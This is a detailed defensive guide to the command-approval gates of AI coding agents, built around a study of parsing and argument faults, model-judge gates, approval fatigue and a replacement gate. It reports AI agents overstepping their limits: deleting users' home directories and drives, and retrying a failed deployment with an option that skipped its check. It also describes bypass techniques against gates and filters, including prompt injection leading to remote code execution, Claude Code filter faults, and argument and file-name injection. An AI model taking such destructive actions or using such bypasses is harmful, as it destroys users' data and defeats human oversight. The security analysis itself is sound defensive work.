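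| Agent | How the gate reads a command | Syntax cases allowed (of 405) | Argument cases allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands held back (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Splits it into words | 55.8% | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | Patterns and words | 44.0% | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen Code | Syntax tree | 54.6% | 47 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Syntax tree | 4.0% | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Syntax tree | 3.7% | 41 | 4 |
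| Continue | Syntax tree | 3.7% | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | Syntax tree | 1.5% | 20 | 28 |
| Codex CLI | Syntax tree | 3.0% | 39 | 37 |

Syntax trees helped much more with disguised commands than with arguments. Five of the six agents that used them allowed 4% or less of the syntax cases, while the two simpler gates allowed about half. However, Codex CLI allowed only 3% of the syntax cases but 71% (39 of 55) of the argument cases.

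Li traced the violations to 17 root causes. Seven are parsing faults, and one is a gate that applies its rules in the wrong order. Five are gaps in the handling of arguments, environment variables or redirections. Two concern Codex CLI's sandbox and its classifier for dangerous commands, and the last two are permissive defaults in headless mode, which a later section covers. Li also sorted the violations by whether approval and execution diverge in parsing, program arguments or the sandbox.

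One of the parsing faults is in tree-sitter-bash, so it affects both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. For certain two-line inputs, the parser treats the second line's command as an argument of the first, but Bash runs it as a separate command. It doesn't appear as a command in the parse tree, so neither agent's deny rules can block it. Li is withholding the exact input until the maintainers fix the fault.

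Qwen Code can run a hidden command without approval even after detecting it. Its checker correctly detects a command substitution and marks the command as needing the user's approval. A later step then applies the user's own rules, and an allow rule for the outer command can override that result. Li attributes Qwen Code's high violation rates in two of the other test suites to this fault, which probably also explains the high figure in the table.

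In the program-argument cases, the gate correctly identifies which program the shell will run, but the arguments make that program do something the policy forbids. All eight agents allowed some of the 55 cases, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe allowed 20, even though it had hand-written checks for 15 individual programs. The next section explains how such arguments work and how a gate can check them.

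The third divergence is that Codex CLI turns off its sandbox, as in the earlier `uniq` example, whenever every command on a line matches an allow rule. It does this even if the user has asked for a read-only sandbox. Li ran all 55 argument cases inside the read-only sandbox without allow rules, and none made a lasting change to a file. With the allow rules in place, 39 would run without a sandbox.

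When no rule matches a command, Codex CLI uses a classifier for dangerous commands, which has a gap similar to those in denylists. It recognises `rm` as dangerous only with the option that forces deletion. It classed 27 of 28 commands that changed or deleted project files as safe, including a recursive deletion. The sandbox stayed on in this mode, but it protected only files outside the project.

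### Trials with real models, and the study's limits

Li then ran the unmodified agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using prompts that asked directly for the test command. In 33 trials per model, across seven of the agents, the user had configured restrictions such as an allowlist or a read-only mode. The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of these trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 24 with DeepSeek.

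The difference reflects the models more than the gates. In six of the nine trials where DeepSeek had no effect, the model never issued a command. In two more, it wrapped the command in another one, which made Mistral Vibe ask for approval. Qwen Code blocked the command in the remaining trial. All 56 control trials, which used harmless and plainly forbidden commands, ended as they should, so the gates were active throughout.

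In another 13 trials per model, the agent ran in a mode that permits the action by default. The effect occurred in all 13 trials with one model and in 10 with the other. Li also ran a smaller test in which the instruction came from a project's README file. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenCode carried out the forbidden action in four of four trials and Roo Code in five of five. With DeepSeek, OpenCode did so in two of four and Roo Code in one of five.

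These trials show that the effects are possible with real products and models, but not how often attackers achieve them, because most of the prompts asked for the command directly. *ParseGap* is also a preprint by a single author, who proposes a replacement gate and so has some interest in showing that existing ones fail. Li reported the faults to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days to respond. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects, so those tools probably won't be fixed. Outsiders can't check every result until Li publishes the withheld inputs.

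The tests also did not count commands that only read files outside the project, though Li's omission matters for the nightly agent. A gate could score perfectly and still let `cat` print a password file.

Public advisories, such as the 171 that Li counted, are independent evidence that such faults occur in practice. Each records a flaw that someone found, but most include little information about whether anyone used it in an attack.

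### A second model as judge

A model that judges commands can recognise a harmful one whatever program it uses. Claude Code's automatic mode uses such a model. The mode first allows edits inside the project and actions that match its built-in safe list or the user's narrower allow rules. The model checks everything else, including most shell commands, in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, which leans towards blocking and handles most commands. If this check flags a command, the model reasons about it at more length before deciding.

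The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the judge's decision. It also leaves out the output of earlier commands, where prompt injections usually appear. An instruction hidden in a log can still mislead the agent, but it can't reach the judge directly.

Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had permitted it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

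Li's benchmark compared a model judge with a conventional gate under the same rules. Ten models worked through 19 tasks, nine of them attacks, with nobody available to approve anything.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median time the gate took per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | About 2 milliseconds |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | About 6 seconds |

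Roo Code's gate stopped few attacks and still interfered with ordinary work. The model judge stopped most attacks and let the agents complete slightly more of the harmless tasks, but it took far longer.

Developers can make a judge stricter. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's judge with artificial cases, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the judge's miss rate from 12% to 7%. A separate test used 72 prompt injections, each tried ten times, against three recent Claude models. None succeeded with the judge switched on, but only 0.09% succeeded without any such safeguards. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so we can learn little about the judge from this test.

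A judging model is a useful extra check, but its approval doesn't prove that a command is safe. The model can also give different answers to similar commands, which makes it harder to test than a fixed rule.

### What people approve

A person may know facts that no gate has access to, such as that a colleague still needs a certain log. In practice, though, users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read the plans more closely.

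Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the vendor running the study replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's judge blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been more careless than they would be on a production server, because mistakes in the test environment couldn't harm their own files. Anthropic also published the study to justify making its judge the default. Even so, a person who has already answered dozens of routine requests can't be relied on to catch a dangerous one.

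Fewer requests would help, and so would clearer ones. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends asking, before approval, exactly which files, account or host a command affects and whether it relies on a broad wildcard. It also suggests asking whether the operation is reversible, whether it might reveal a password or key, and whether a read-only command could get the same information. For a command such as `gzip /var/log/shop/*.log`, the prompt alone can't answer the first of these questions, because the shell hasn't yet filled in the file names. (A later section deals with prompts that show a misleading path.)

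### Accidents and approval fatigue

Many people who use a simple approval gate worry less about attackers than about an agent deleting the wrong thing. They can fairly argue that an agent making a mistake has no reason to disguise its command and will usually propose an ordinary `rm`, which even a crude denylist catches. Fixed rules also save people from repeatedly approving commands like `ls`, which leaves them more attention for unusual requests.

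Anthropic's internal log of such accidents includes an agent that deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction and another that attempted to migrate a production database. An ordinary rule requiring approval for these commands could have given someone a chance to stop them.

An allowlist of program names helps prevent accidents only if the harmful program isn't on it. The gate in the original nightly setup allows `rm` because the job needs it. If the agent gets a date wrong and tries to delete last week's logs, the gate lets the command run because `rm` is on the list.

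An agent may also try to get around a refusal without any bad intent. In another case from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Agents can come up with many of the alternative commands that people writing denylists forget. If a denylist blocks `rm`, an agent trying to finish its task may delete the file with another program.

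Saving people's attention is a good reason to have an allowlist, but it also tempts them to allow too much. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.js, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any program the agent writes. Claude Code ignores these broad rules in automatic mode, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

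Some conventional gates substantially reduce successful attacks. In another of Li's benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 146 of 250 runs without a gate, 129 with Cline's gate, and 39 with OpenCode's. All 39 used output redirection, which OpenCode's gate didn't check. A gate is worth having as long as the setup doesn't depend on it catching every attack.

### What to allow

The safest allowlist contains few commands and says as much as possible about each one. After the changes in the previous section, the nightly agent no longer needs `find`, `gzip` or `rm`. Its gate can allow three things:

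- `ls -l /var/log/shop`, exactly as written
- `sudo -u shop /usr/local/sbin/tidy-shop-logs`, exactly as written
- `cat` followed by one plain path to a log in `/var/log/shop`

Many harnesses can only match the beginning of a command, so a rule that allows `cat` accepts anything that follows it, including paths to other files. If the administrator can restrict the harness's own file-reading tool to one directory, it may be better to use that tool and leave `cat` off the list of approved commands.

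Programs that can run other programs, including shells, script interpreters, package managers and tools such as BusyBox, don't belong on the allowlist. The administrator should also check for rules the harness saved when someone clicked "always allow", since a quick approval of one command can permanently allow many others.

The gate should require approval for any line its parser can't fully interpret. For a short list like this one, it can limit automatic approval to a single command made of plain words. Wildcards, variables, command substitutions, redirections, line continuations and a second command would all need approval, even if the programs are on the list. This rule would have stopped the patched OpenClaw parser fault because it doesn't depend on interpreting the unusual syntax. It doesn't help if the parser misreads a line without reporting an error, as tree-sitter-bash does, so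 the gate should also reject line breaks in the raw text before parsing.

Parsing failures are not dangerous if the gate requires approval for any command that can't be parsed. The checker in *CARE* (2026), which combines a parser with a model judge, couldn't parse 11% of 65 dangerous Bash commands. If the gate had allowed unparsed commands, these would all have run.

Stricter gates also hold back more harmless commands. Codex CLI automatically accepts only plain words joined by a few operators, and it held back 37 of the 161 harmless commands in Li's tests. The four gates that applied Li's policy and held back fewer than 4% of the harmless commands each allowed between 12 and 53 of 316 commands that were not read-only. For an agent that does one narrow job, extra approval requests should be rare, and the administrator can allow an exact command if requests for it keep coming up. A programmer's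 agent uses a much wider range of commands, so a model judge can handle the routine requests, and a person can review those that would change production systems, as Anthropic itself still recommends.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that the harness run allowed commands without a shell, starting the program directly with a list of arguments so that no second interpretation can change the command. Li's replacement gate, ShellPlan (discussed in the next section), also does this. If an agent doesn't offer this option, the administrator can at least check that adding an allow rule doesn't switch off the sandbox.

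Deny rules are still useful for actions that should never run, even with a person's approval. In most agents they take priority over allow rules, so they can block commands that an overly broad allow rule would let through. For the nightly agent, a rule against `rm` could stop a mistaken deletion, but it should not be the only safeguard, so `logagent` also has no permission to delete the logs.

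## Checking the arguments of an allowed command

The nightly agent's gate still has one open-ended rule, which permits `cat` followed by a plain path to a log. To apply it, the gate has to check the arguments, the words after the program's name. An otherwise harmless program can do harm with the wrong arguments, and security researchers use the term "argument injection" for attacks that exploit this.

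### Options and operands

An argument vector doesn't mark which strings are settings and which are file names. The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, describes the usual convention, in which an argument that starts with a hyphen is an option that changes what the program does. Some options take a value. The remaining arguments are operands, usually the files to work on. In `sort -k 2 sales.txt`, the option `-k` takes the value `2`, and `sales.txt` is the operand.

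A gate can't determine from a command's text alone which words are options and which are values. It also needs each tool's option rules, such as the rule that `sort`'s `-k` takes a value, and if one rule is wrong, it may misread every word that follows. Most standard tools follow the convention of starting options with a hyphen, according to The Open Group, but some don't, such as the copying tool `dd`, which takes its settings as `name=value`.

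The convention also causes trouble for files whose names begin with a hyphen. Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* gives the example of a file called `-hello`. If someone runs `ls -hello` to list it, `ls` interprets each letter as an option. In most programs, a separate `--` marks the end of the options, so `ls -- -hello` lists the file.

### A file name that becomes an option

An attacker can use this confusion to change what a command does without editing its text. Suppose the original nightly agent, running as root, changes to a directory under `/var/log/shop` and runs `rm *` to remove loose files. The directory contains a log, `monday.log`, and a subdirectory, `orders`. An intruder who controls the `shop` account has added an empty file called `-rf`.

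1. The gate reads `rm *` and finds `rm` on the allowlist.
2. The shell replaces the asterisk with the names in the directory. The argument vector is now `rm`, `-rf`, `monday.log`, `orders`.
3. The kernel starts `rm` with these four strings.
4. `rm` reads `-rf` as two options, `-r` for deleting directories with their contents and `-f` for not asking questions.
5. `rm` deletes `monday.log`, `orders` and everything inside `orders`. The file called `-rf` survives, because `rm` never treated it as a file.

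Without the planted file, `rm` would not have deleted `orders`, because it does not delete directories by default. The position of `-rf` in the list makes no difference, because GNU `rm` also accepts options after file names.

The table compares three remedies.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `--` before the operands, as in `rm -- *` | A later word with a hyphen acting as an option | Options before the marker, extra operands, and programs that don't honour it |
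| `./` before the file name, as in `rm ./*` | A file name starting with a hyphen, in any program | Arguments that aren't paths, such as search terms |
| A separate argument vector, passed without a shell | The shell splitting words, expanding wildcards or starting a second command | The program's own interpretation of each string |

`echo` and `test` do not treat `--` as the end of options, as Bash Hackers Wiki notes. `find` accepts `--` but still treats a word that starts with a hyphen as part of its search expression. `--` also fails directly after an option that requires a value, because the program uses it as that value.

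Passing a command's arguments as a separate vector, without a shell, avoids the shell's dangers but also disables wildcard expansion, so `rm *` would look for a file named `*`. If the harness lists the directory itself and passes the bare filenames, `rm` can again treat a file named `-rf` as an option.

The command `gzip /var/log/shop/*.log` from the first section is safe from this attack because every expanded name starts with a slash. Running `gzip *.log` from inside that directory is unsafe. If the directory contains a file called `--suffix=.log`, `gzip` treats the name as an option that makes `.log` the suffix for compressed files, and it skips every log as already compressed. The `tidy-shop-logs` script avoids this because `find`'s `-execdir` puts `./` in front of each name.

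### Inspection tools that write files or start programs

Attackers who can influence a command's arguments directly don't need a planted file, because many tools that people think of as read-only have documented features that write files or run other programs. `sort`, like `uniq` in the earlier example, can write its result to a file, and it can compress its temporary files with any program the caller names. Git can send the output of `diff` or `show` to a file. The search tool ripgrep can run another program on each file before searching it, which is useful for formats such as PDF.

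An allowed command can write files or run other commands even without a dangerous option on its command line. The text editor `sed` takes a short script as an argument, and in GNU's version the script can write files or run shell commands. Li found that Mistral Vibe's path check stopped a `uniq` command that named a file outside the project, but missed a `sed` command that affected the same file because the path was inside the script. Environment variables set at the start of a command line can have similar effects. One makes Git write a trace to a file, and another makes ripgrep load more options from a configuration file.

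### Attacks through pre-approved commands

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published in October 2025, shows what attackers can do with such features. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.) The security company attacked three popular agents that ran some commands without approval, and in each case a single prompt let it run code of its choice. The company doesn't name the products because their vendors were still dealing with the reports.

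One agent could run a project's unit tests without asking for approval. The test command for the Go programming language has an option that runs the tests through another program. The attacker claimed in the prompt that the team usually worked this way, and the model used the option to start a shell that downloaded and ran the attacker's code. Neither the shell nor the download tool was on the agent's list of safe commands.

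Another agent blocked well-known options such as `find`'s `-exec` and asked before creating files, but it did not restrict `git show` or ripgrep. Trail of Bits used Git's formatting and output options to write a short script to a file, then ran the script by setting Bash as ripgrep's preprocessor.

The third agent gave the model a file-search tool instead of letting it write commands. The agent checked the model's input and built the argument vector for `fd`, a search program, without using a shell. But it put the search term directly in the vector, where `fd` could read it as an option. When Trail of Bits asked the agent to search for a term that looked like one of `fd`'s options, `fd` ran a Python file that the agent had just created. Putting `--` before the search term would have prevented this.

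According to Trail of Bits, the same prompts also work when an attacker hides them in code comments, repositories or logs. The article gives no success rates, and outsiders can't check its results without knowing which products were tested. But the features the attacks rely on are real, and the `fd` case shows that running commands without a shell doesn't prevent them, since that agent already did so. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a sandbox as the main defence. Where that isn't possible, it prefers purpose-built tools to lists of safe commands, and the tools should put `--` before any input.

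### The faults in Claude Code's argument filters

Claude Code allowed some read-only commands by default and used a text pattern for each one to reject arguments known to be harmful. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) of GMO Flatt Security describes eight faults in this scheme that let an attacker run any command without approval.

Some of the patterns were incomplete. The one for `man`, which displays manual pages, blocked the options that choose a program for displaying text but not the one that chooses a program for displaying HTML. The pattern for `sort` blocked the option to write to a file but not the one that chooses a compression program. The shell's `history` command could add a line to its record and append the record to a startup file, which the next shell would run. The `sed` pattern didn't cover the script command that runs a shell.

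Git's pattern blocked an option's full name, but Git also accepts unambiguous abbreviations. OpenClaw's gate had the same fault with `sort`.

Claude Code's pattern for `xargs`, a program that starts other programs, mistakenly allowed a value after every option. In `xargs -t touch echo`, the pattern matched `touch` as the value of `-t` and `echo` as the program to run. But `-t` takes no value, so `xargs` ran `touch`.

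In the remaining two cases, the shell changed the text after the check. The variable `IFS` normally holds a space and other separators. An attacker could write a search term with this variable in place of spaces, and the shell would then split the term into several arguments, including ripgrep's preprocessor option. Bash can also process a variable's value as if it were a command prompt, which may contain a command substitution. An attacker could assemble the substitution from pieces that each passed the filter.

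Anthropic replaced the blocked patterns with an allowlist of arguments in version 1.0.93. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) rates the faults 8.7 out of 10 under CVSS version 4. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), names only two causes, the separator variable and short options, and adds that a reliable attack requires untrusted text in the model's context. A developer who relied on that record to check another product would miss most of the faults RyotaK listed.

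### Argument bugs in sudo and pkexec

Even programs designed to control privileges have mishandled their arguments. Researchers at the security company Qualys found two such bugs, each of which let any local user become root. An agent in a restricted account could have exploited either one, because neither requires permission to use `sudo`.

CVE-2021-3156 was a bug in `sudo` that went unnoticed for almost ten years, until January 2021. When `sudo` runs a command through a shell, it puts a backslash before each special character in the arguments, then removes the backslashes later while copying the arguments into a block of memory. If a user started `sudo` under its other name, `sudoedit`, with a certain option, `sudo` skipped adding the backslashes but still removed them. An argument ending in a single backslash then made the copying code miss the end of the string and keep writing past the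 end of the block. An attacker could control what it wrote there.

`pkexec` is similar to `sudo` and comes with many Linux desktops. In January 2022, Qualys published CVE-2021-4034, a bug that had been in `pkexec` since its first version in 2009. An argument vector normally starts with the program's own name, so `pkexec` read the command to run from the next position. But Linux allowed a caller to pass an empty vector. The environment variables follow the arguments in memory, so `pkexec` read the first variable instead, treated it as a program name and overwrote it with the program's full path. An attacker could use this overwrite to restore a dangerous variable that the system removes when a set-user-ID program starts. That variable made `pkexec` load the attacker's code as root.

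Updates fixed both bugs long ago, and Linux 5.18 and later insert an empty string if a caller passes no arguments. The bugs still matter for agents because an old server image may contain them, and a restricted account is only as secure as the privileged programs it can start.

Two parts of `sudo` handled the same arguments differently, one as if backslashes had been added and the other as if they had not. A similar mismatch occurs when a gate checks an argument as if its variables were already expanded and the shell expands them afterward. An agent can expose this kind of mismatch through an ordinary mistake.

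### Deletions caused by variables and stray words

The crontab example in the first section lost its directory name because a variable was unset. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a more complicated case from 19 July 2026, when Claude Code was clearing cache directories for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. It told `find` to start a second shell for each directory and delete the contents of `$1`, which was meant to hold the directory's path. But the agent had put the second shell's instructions in double quotation marks, so the first shell filled in `$1`, which had no value there, before the second shell started. The second shell therefore received an instruction to delete `/*`, meaning everything in the root directory.

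By default, GNU `rm` does not delete `/`, but this doesn't help here because the shell expands `/*` into separate paths such as `/bin` and `/etc`. Single quotes would have stopped the first shell from expanding `$1` before passing the command to the second.

Anyone who knows the shell can confirm that the printed command behaves this way. The rest of the story depends on one user's report, which, according to the blog, Anthropic had not answered by early September. The blog attributes the extent of the damage to elevated privileges, but the command ran `rm` as `www-data`, the web server's account, rather than as root. Files on the machine's Windows drives were more likely lost because Windows Subsystem for Linux normally lets every Linux account write to those drives.

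OpenAI has confirmed a different mistake with a variable. In July 2026, several people reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while working in Codex. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac and the engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex engineering team, explained that in most cases Codex was running with full access and no sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to override `HOME`, which holds the path of the user's home directory, to create a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

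Sottiaux didn't publish the commands. One way to make this mistake is to set the variable in front of a command, as in `HOME=/tmp/work make`, which changes it for that command only. If the agent then deletes `$HOME` to clean up, the shell substitutes the original path. OpenAI's explanation doesn't obviously cover Lemos's database, and the company offered it only for the most common cases. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said that system prompts urging the model to be persistent made them worse.

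A space can also split one path into two. If the variable `DIR` holds `/srv/shop old`, the command `rm -r $DIR` deletes `/srv/shop` and then tries to delete `old` in the current directory. Double quotation marks around the variable prevent this.

Quoting arguments doesn't help if the model itself adds an unwanted path. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the data on a user's Mac with a command whose arguments were three project directories followed by `~/`, the home directory. Claude identified the command from the user's log, but its diagnosis, quoted by Willison (2025), doesn't explain why the model added `~/`.

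### Deletions caused by quoting and the working directory

The best documented of these accidents happened on Windows in June 2026. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on Cursor's forum, includes the exact command from the editor's records. The user had asked the agent to move a project folder to another drive. After moving it, the agent tried to delete the old folder, which was now empty. The misquoted command deleted about 200 GB of files, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

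The agent was working in PowerShell and used it to start `cmd`, the older Windows shell. To put quotation marks inside a quoted string, it placed a backslash before the inner ones, as in Bash. PowerShell uses a backtick for this, as Notebookcheck points out in a report on a similar case, and treats the backslash as an ordinary character, so the quotation mark after it ends the string. The delete command can then receive a lone backslash as its path, which in Windows means the root of the current drive.

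The recorded output supports this account: it lists many protected files, far outside the project folder, that the command had failed to delete. Cursor's staff replied that the report matched behaviour they already knew about on Windows, and gave no date for a fix. The agent's separate file-deletion tool had asked for approval a step earlier, but the shell command ran without approval. Cursor's deletion protection would have been little help because it mostly recognises `rm`.

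Similar reports suggest this wasn't an isolated event. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a script that should have removed Python's cache folders but instead emptied an F: drive, though its only source is a Reddit post. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes a deletion in May on a company's Windows server, where the agent had Administrator rights. In *Agent Shell*, a forum post about a deletion on 28 July, the recorded command has the same nested quotation marks as the one from June.

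An agent can also run a correct command in the wrong directory. Some harnesses keep one shell open for the whole session, while others start a new one for each tool call, which loses any directory change made in the previous call. If the agent runs `cd /var/log/shop/old` in one call and `rm *.log` in the next, it may delete the logs in the directory where the harness started. An administrator can check which kind a harness is by having the agent run `cd /tmp` and then, in a separate call, `pwd`, which prints the current directory.

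Putting both steps in one call solves this only if they are joined by `&&`, which runs the second command only if the first succeeds. With a semicolon, `rm` runs even if the directory doesn't exist.

### ShellPlan

A gate that checks a command's text before the shell expands it can't catch an empty variable or a planted file name, and a gate that ignores arguments can't catch dangerous options. Li designed ShellPlan to deal with both problems by replacing the gate's parser and the shell with a single program.

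ShellPlan parses the command text once into a plan that lists each program with its arguments and redirections. It supports only part of Bash's grammar and sends everything else for approval. It then checks each command against a specification for that program, which lists the permitted options, the options that take values and the number of operands. `uniq` may have only one operand, so a command that names an output file as a second operand fails the check. `sort` may not write to a file or name a compression program. For `sed`, ShellPlan turns on GNU `sed`'s restricted mode, in which scripts can't write files or run commands.

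If the plan passes, ShellPlan expands the variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again. A file named like a forbidden option fails this second check. ShellPlan then starts each program directly through `execve`, so no shell can interpret the text differently.

Much of ShellPlan's protection comes from the specifications. An earlier version without them still allowed 32 of the 55 argument cases that Li had used to test other gates. The specifications also have to be correct, so Li checked whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value, which is what Claude Code's `xargs` filter got wrong. An early round of checks found nine errors in the specifications, and the last found none.

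In the ten-model benchmark from the previous section, none of the 90 attacks succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a gate and 6 with a model as judge. With a sample of this size, the true success rate could still be as high as 4%. ShellPlan needed about a millisecond per task, far less than the judge. It also stopped all the attacks in Li's benchmark of 250 runs.

The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without a gate. Most of the difference comes from 40 tasks in which Li asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to see whether the agents would find another way. They completed 25 of these with ShellPlan and all 40 without a gate. On the other 60, which were ordinary programming tasks, they completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without a gate.

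ShellPlan's effect on ordinary work also depended on the model. The six most capable models completed all 36 of their ordinary tasks with or without it. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks with it and 33 without it. A company that runs a small model on its own hardware can therefore expect more failed jobs with ShellPlan, at least when nobody is available to approve the commands it holds back.

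Li also replayed commands from recorded agent sessions. In sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75%, slightly more than Codex CLI's gate. In sessions from OpenHands, an open-source agent, it admitted none of 108. Every command there began by using `cd` to change to the project directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support because it doesn't track the working directory.

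This result is awkward because starting each command with `cd` is a sensible precaution when an agent can't rely on the previous directory. Li suggests adding directory tracking to ShellPlan, which would solve the problem. Without it, ShellPlan is a poor fit for agents that take this precaution.

Specifications can't make every program safe. When Li also allowed pytest, a program that runs Python tests, 44 of the 398 steps that ShellPlan admitted had forbidden effects, all from test runs. A test can contain any code, so restricting pytest's options doesn't restrict what the tests do. The same applies to the Go tests that Trail of Bits exploited. Test runners like these need a sandbox.

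Li's first audit of ShellPlan's code found eight security faults and the second found six. The final version still has a known gap in its protection of Git's files when an agent is allowed to write to the project. Administrators can't install ShellPlan yet because Li plans to release it after the disclosure period, but they can apply the same method to a few commands themselves.

### A narrow tool for reading logs

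The nightly agent needs only one command with a variable argument, the one that reads a log. If the harness supports custom tools, a short Python function can replace the `cat` rule:

```
import re, subprocess

def read_log(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r'[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9._-]*\.log', name):
        raise ValueError('not a log name')
    path = '/var/log/shop/' + name
    return subprocess.run(['/usr/bin/cat', '--', path],
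                          capture_output=True, check=True).stdout
```

The model supplies only a file name, which must start with a letter or digit and can't contain a slash or a space. The function adds the directory and starts `cat` directly, without a shell. The full path already prevents `cat` from treating the name as an option, so `--` is redundant here, but it still helps if someone later changes how the function builds the path. The function doesn't check whether the file is a symbolic link to another file.

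For a broader allowlist, the administrator can look up each program in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of Unix programs that can start other programs or write files, as Trail of Bits recommends. If a listed feature isn't needed, the gate should accept only the options and number of operands that the job requires, because a list of forbidden options is likely to be incomplete.

Scripts that delete files also need protection against empty variables. In Bash, `${LOGDIR:?}` stops the command with an error if `LOGDIR` is unset or empty, whereas the common setting `set -u` catches only unset variables. Neither catches a variable that holds the wrong path, as in the Codex deletions, so a script can also resolve the path and stop if it is the root directory, a home directory or anything outside the directory the script is meant to clean. On Windows, PowerShell's `Remove-Item` with the `-LiteralPath`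 option avoids passing the path through a second shell.

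## Checking a file and then using it

The `read_log` function builds every path itself, but an intruder who controls the `shop` account can still change which file it reads by replacing `monday.log` with a symbolic link. The `cat` command then prints the file the link points to, if `logagent` has permission to read it. That file might hold the harness's key for its model provider.

The kernel looks up a path again each time a program uses it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) compares a path to an indirect pointer, because another process may change any of the directories it leads through. It compares a file descriptor to a direct pointer, which other processes can't redirect.

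The gap between checking a path and using it is dangerous only if an attacker can change where the path leads during that gap. A program with this gap can therefore be safe in a directory that only root can change but exploitable in one that belongs to `shop`.

### The race between access() and open()

The best-known example involves programs that run as root on behalf of an ordinary user. Some versions of the terminal program `xterm` ran as root and could save a session to a file of the user's choice. They were supposed to write only to files that the user could already change. Since root can write to almost any file, such a program needs a separate check. The Unix system call `access()` tests a path against the rights of the user who started the program.

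Several versions of `xterm` called `access()` and then `open()`, which gave an attacker the following opportunity:

1. The program calls `access()` on `/tmp/X`, a file the attacker owns, and the kernel reports that the user may write to it.
2. The attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a link to `/etc/passwd` under the same name.
3. The program calls `open()` on `/tmp/X`, and the kernel opens the password file with root's rights.
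4. The program writes the session into the password file.

The mail program `binmail` had a flaw of this kind. It checked that a user's mailbox wasn't a symbolic link, then opened the mailbox as root to add a letter. An attacker who replaced the mailbox with a link to the password file between those two steps could add a line to that file and log in as root without a password.

A harness repeats this pattern when it checks that a path lies inside the project and then passes the path to a tool.

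*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proved that no sequence of such calls is guaranteed to close the gap. The proof assumes that a program can check a user's rights only through a path, that no single call both checks and opens a file, and that the attacker can win any race. The attacker can then put a harmless file in place just before each check and put the protected file back just after it. Every check finds the harmless file and every other call finds the protected one, so the program detects no inconsistency.

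They also measured how often an attacker wins in practice.

| Machine | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, one processor | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| FreeBSD, one processor | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| Sun workstation from the early 1990s, one processor | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
| Solaris, two processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

On a fast single processor, the program usually finished both calls before the attacker's process ran. With two processors, the attacker's process could run at the same time, and it won about 12% of the races. Although the hardware was old, that figure is the most relevant one because almost every server now has several processors.

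### Why repeating the check doesn't help

Dean and Hu suggested that the program repeat the two calls *k* more times and confirm that it opened the same file each time, so that an attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p* to the power 2*k* + 1. With *p* at 0.12 and seven repetitions, that is roughly 1.5 in 100 trillion.

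A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, defeated this defence in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. They gave the program a path through thousands of nested directories, so the kernel had to wait for the disk during each lookup. Unix records when someone last followed a symbolic link, and their attack program watched that record to tell when each call had begun and time its swaps. The chance of winning a race rose to nearly 1, so winning 15 races was hardly more difficult than winning one.

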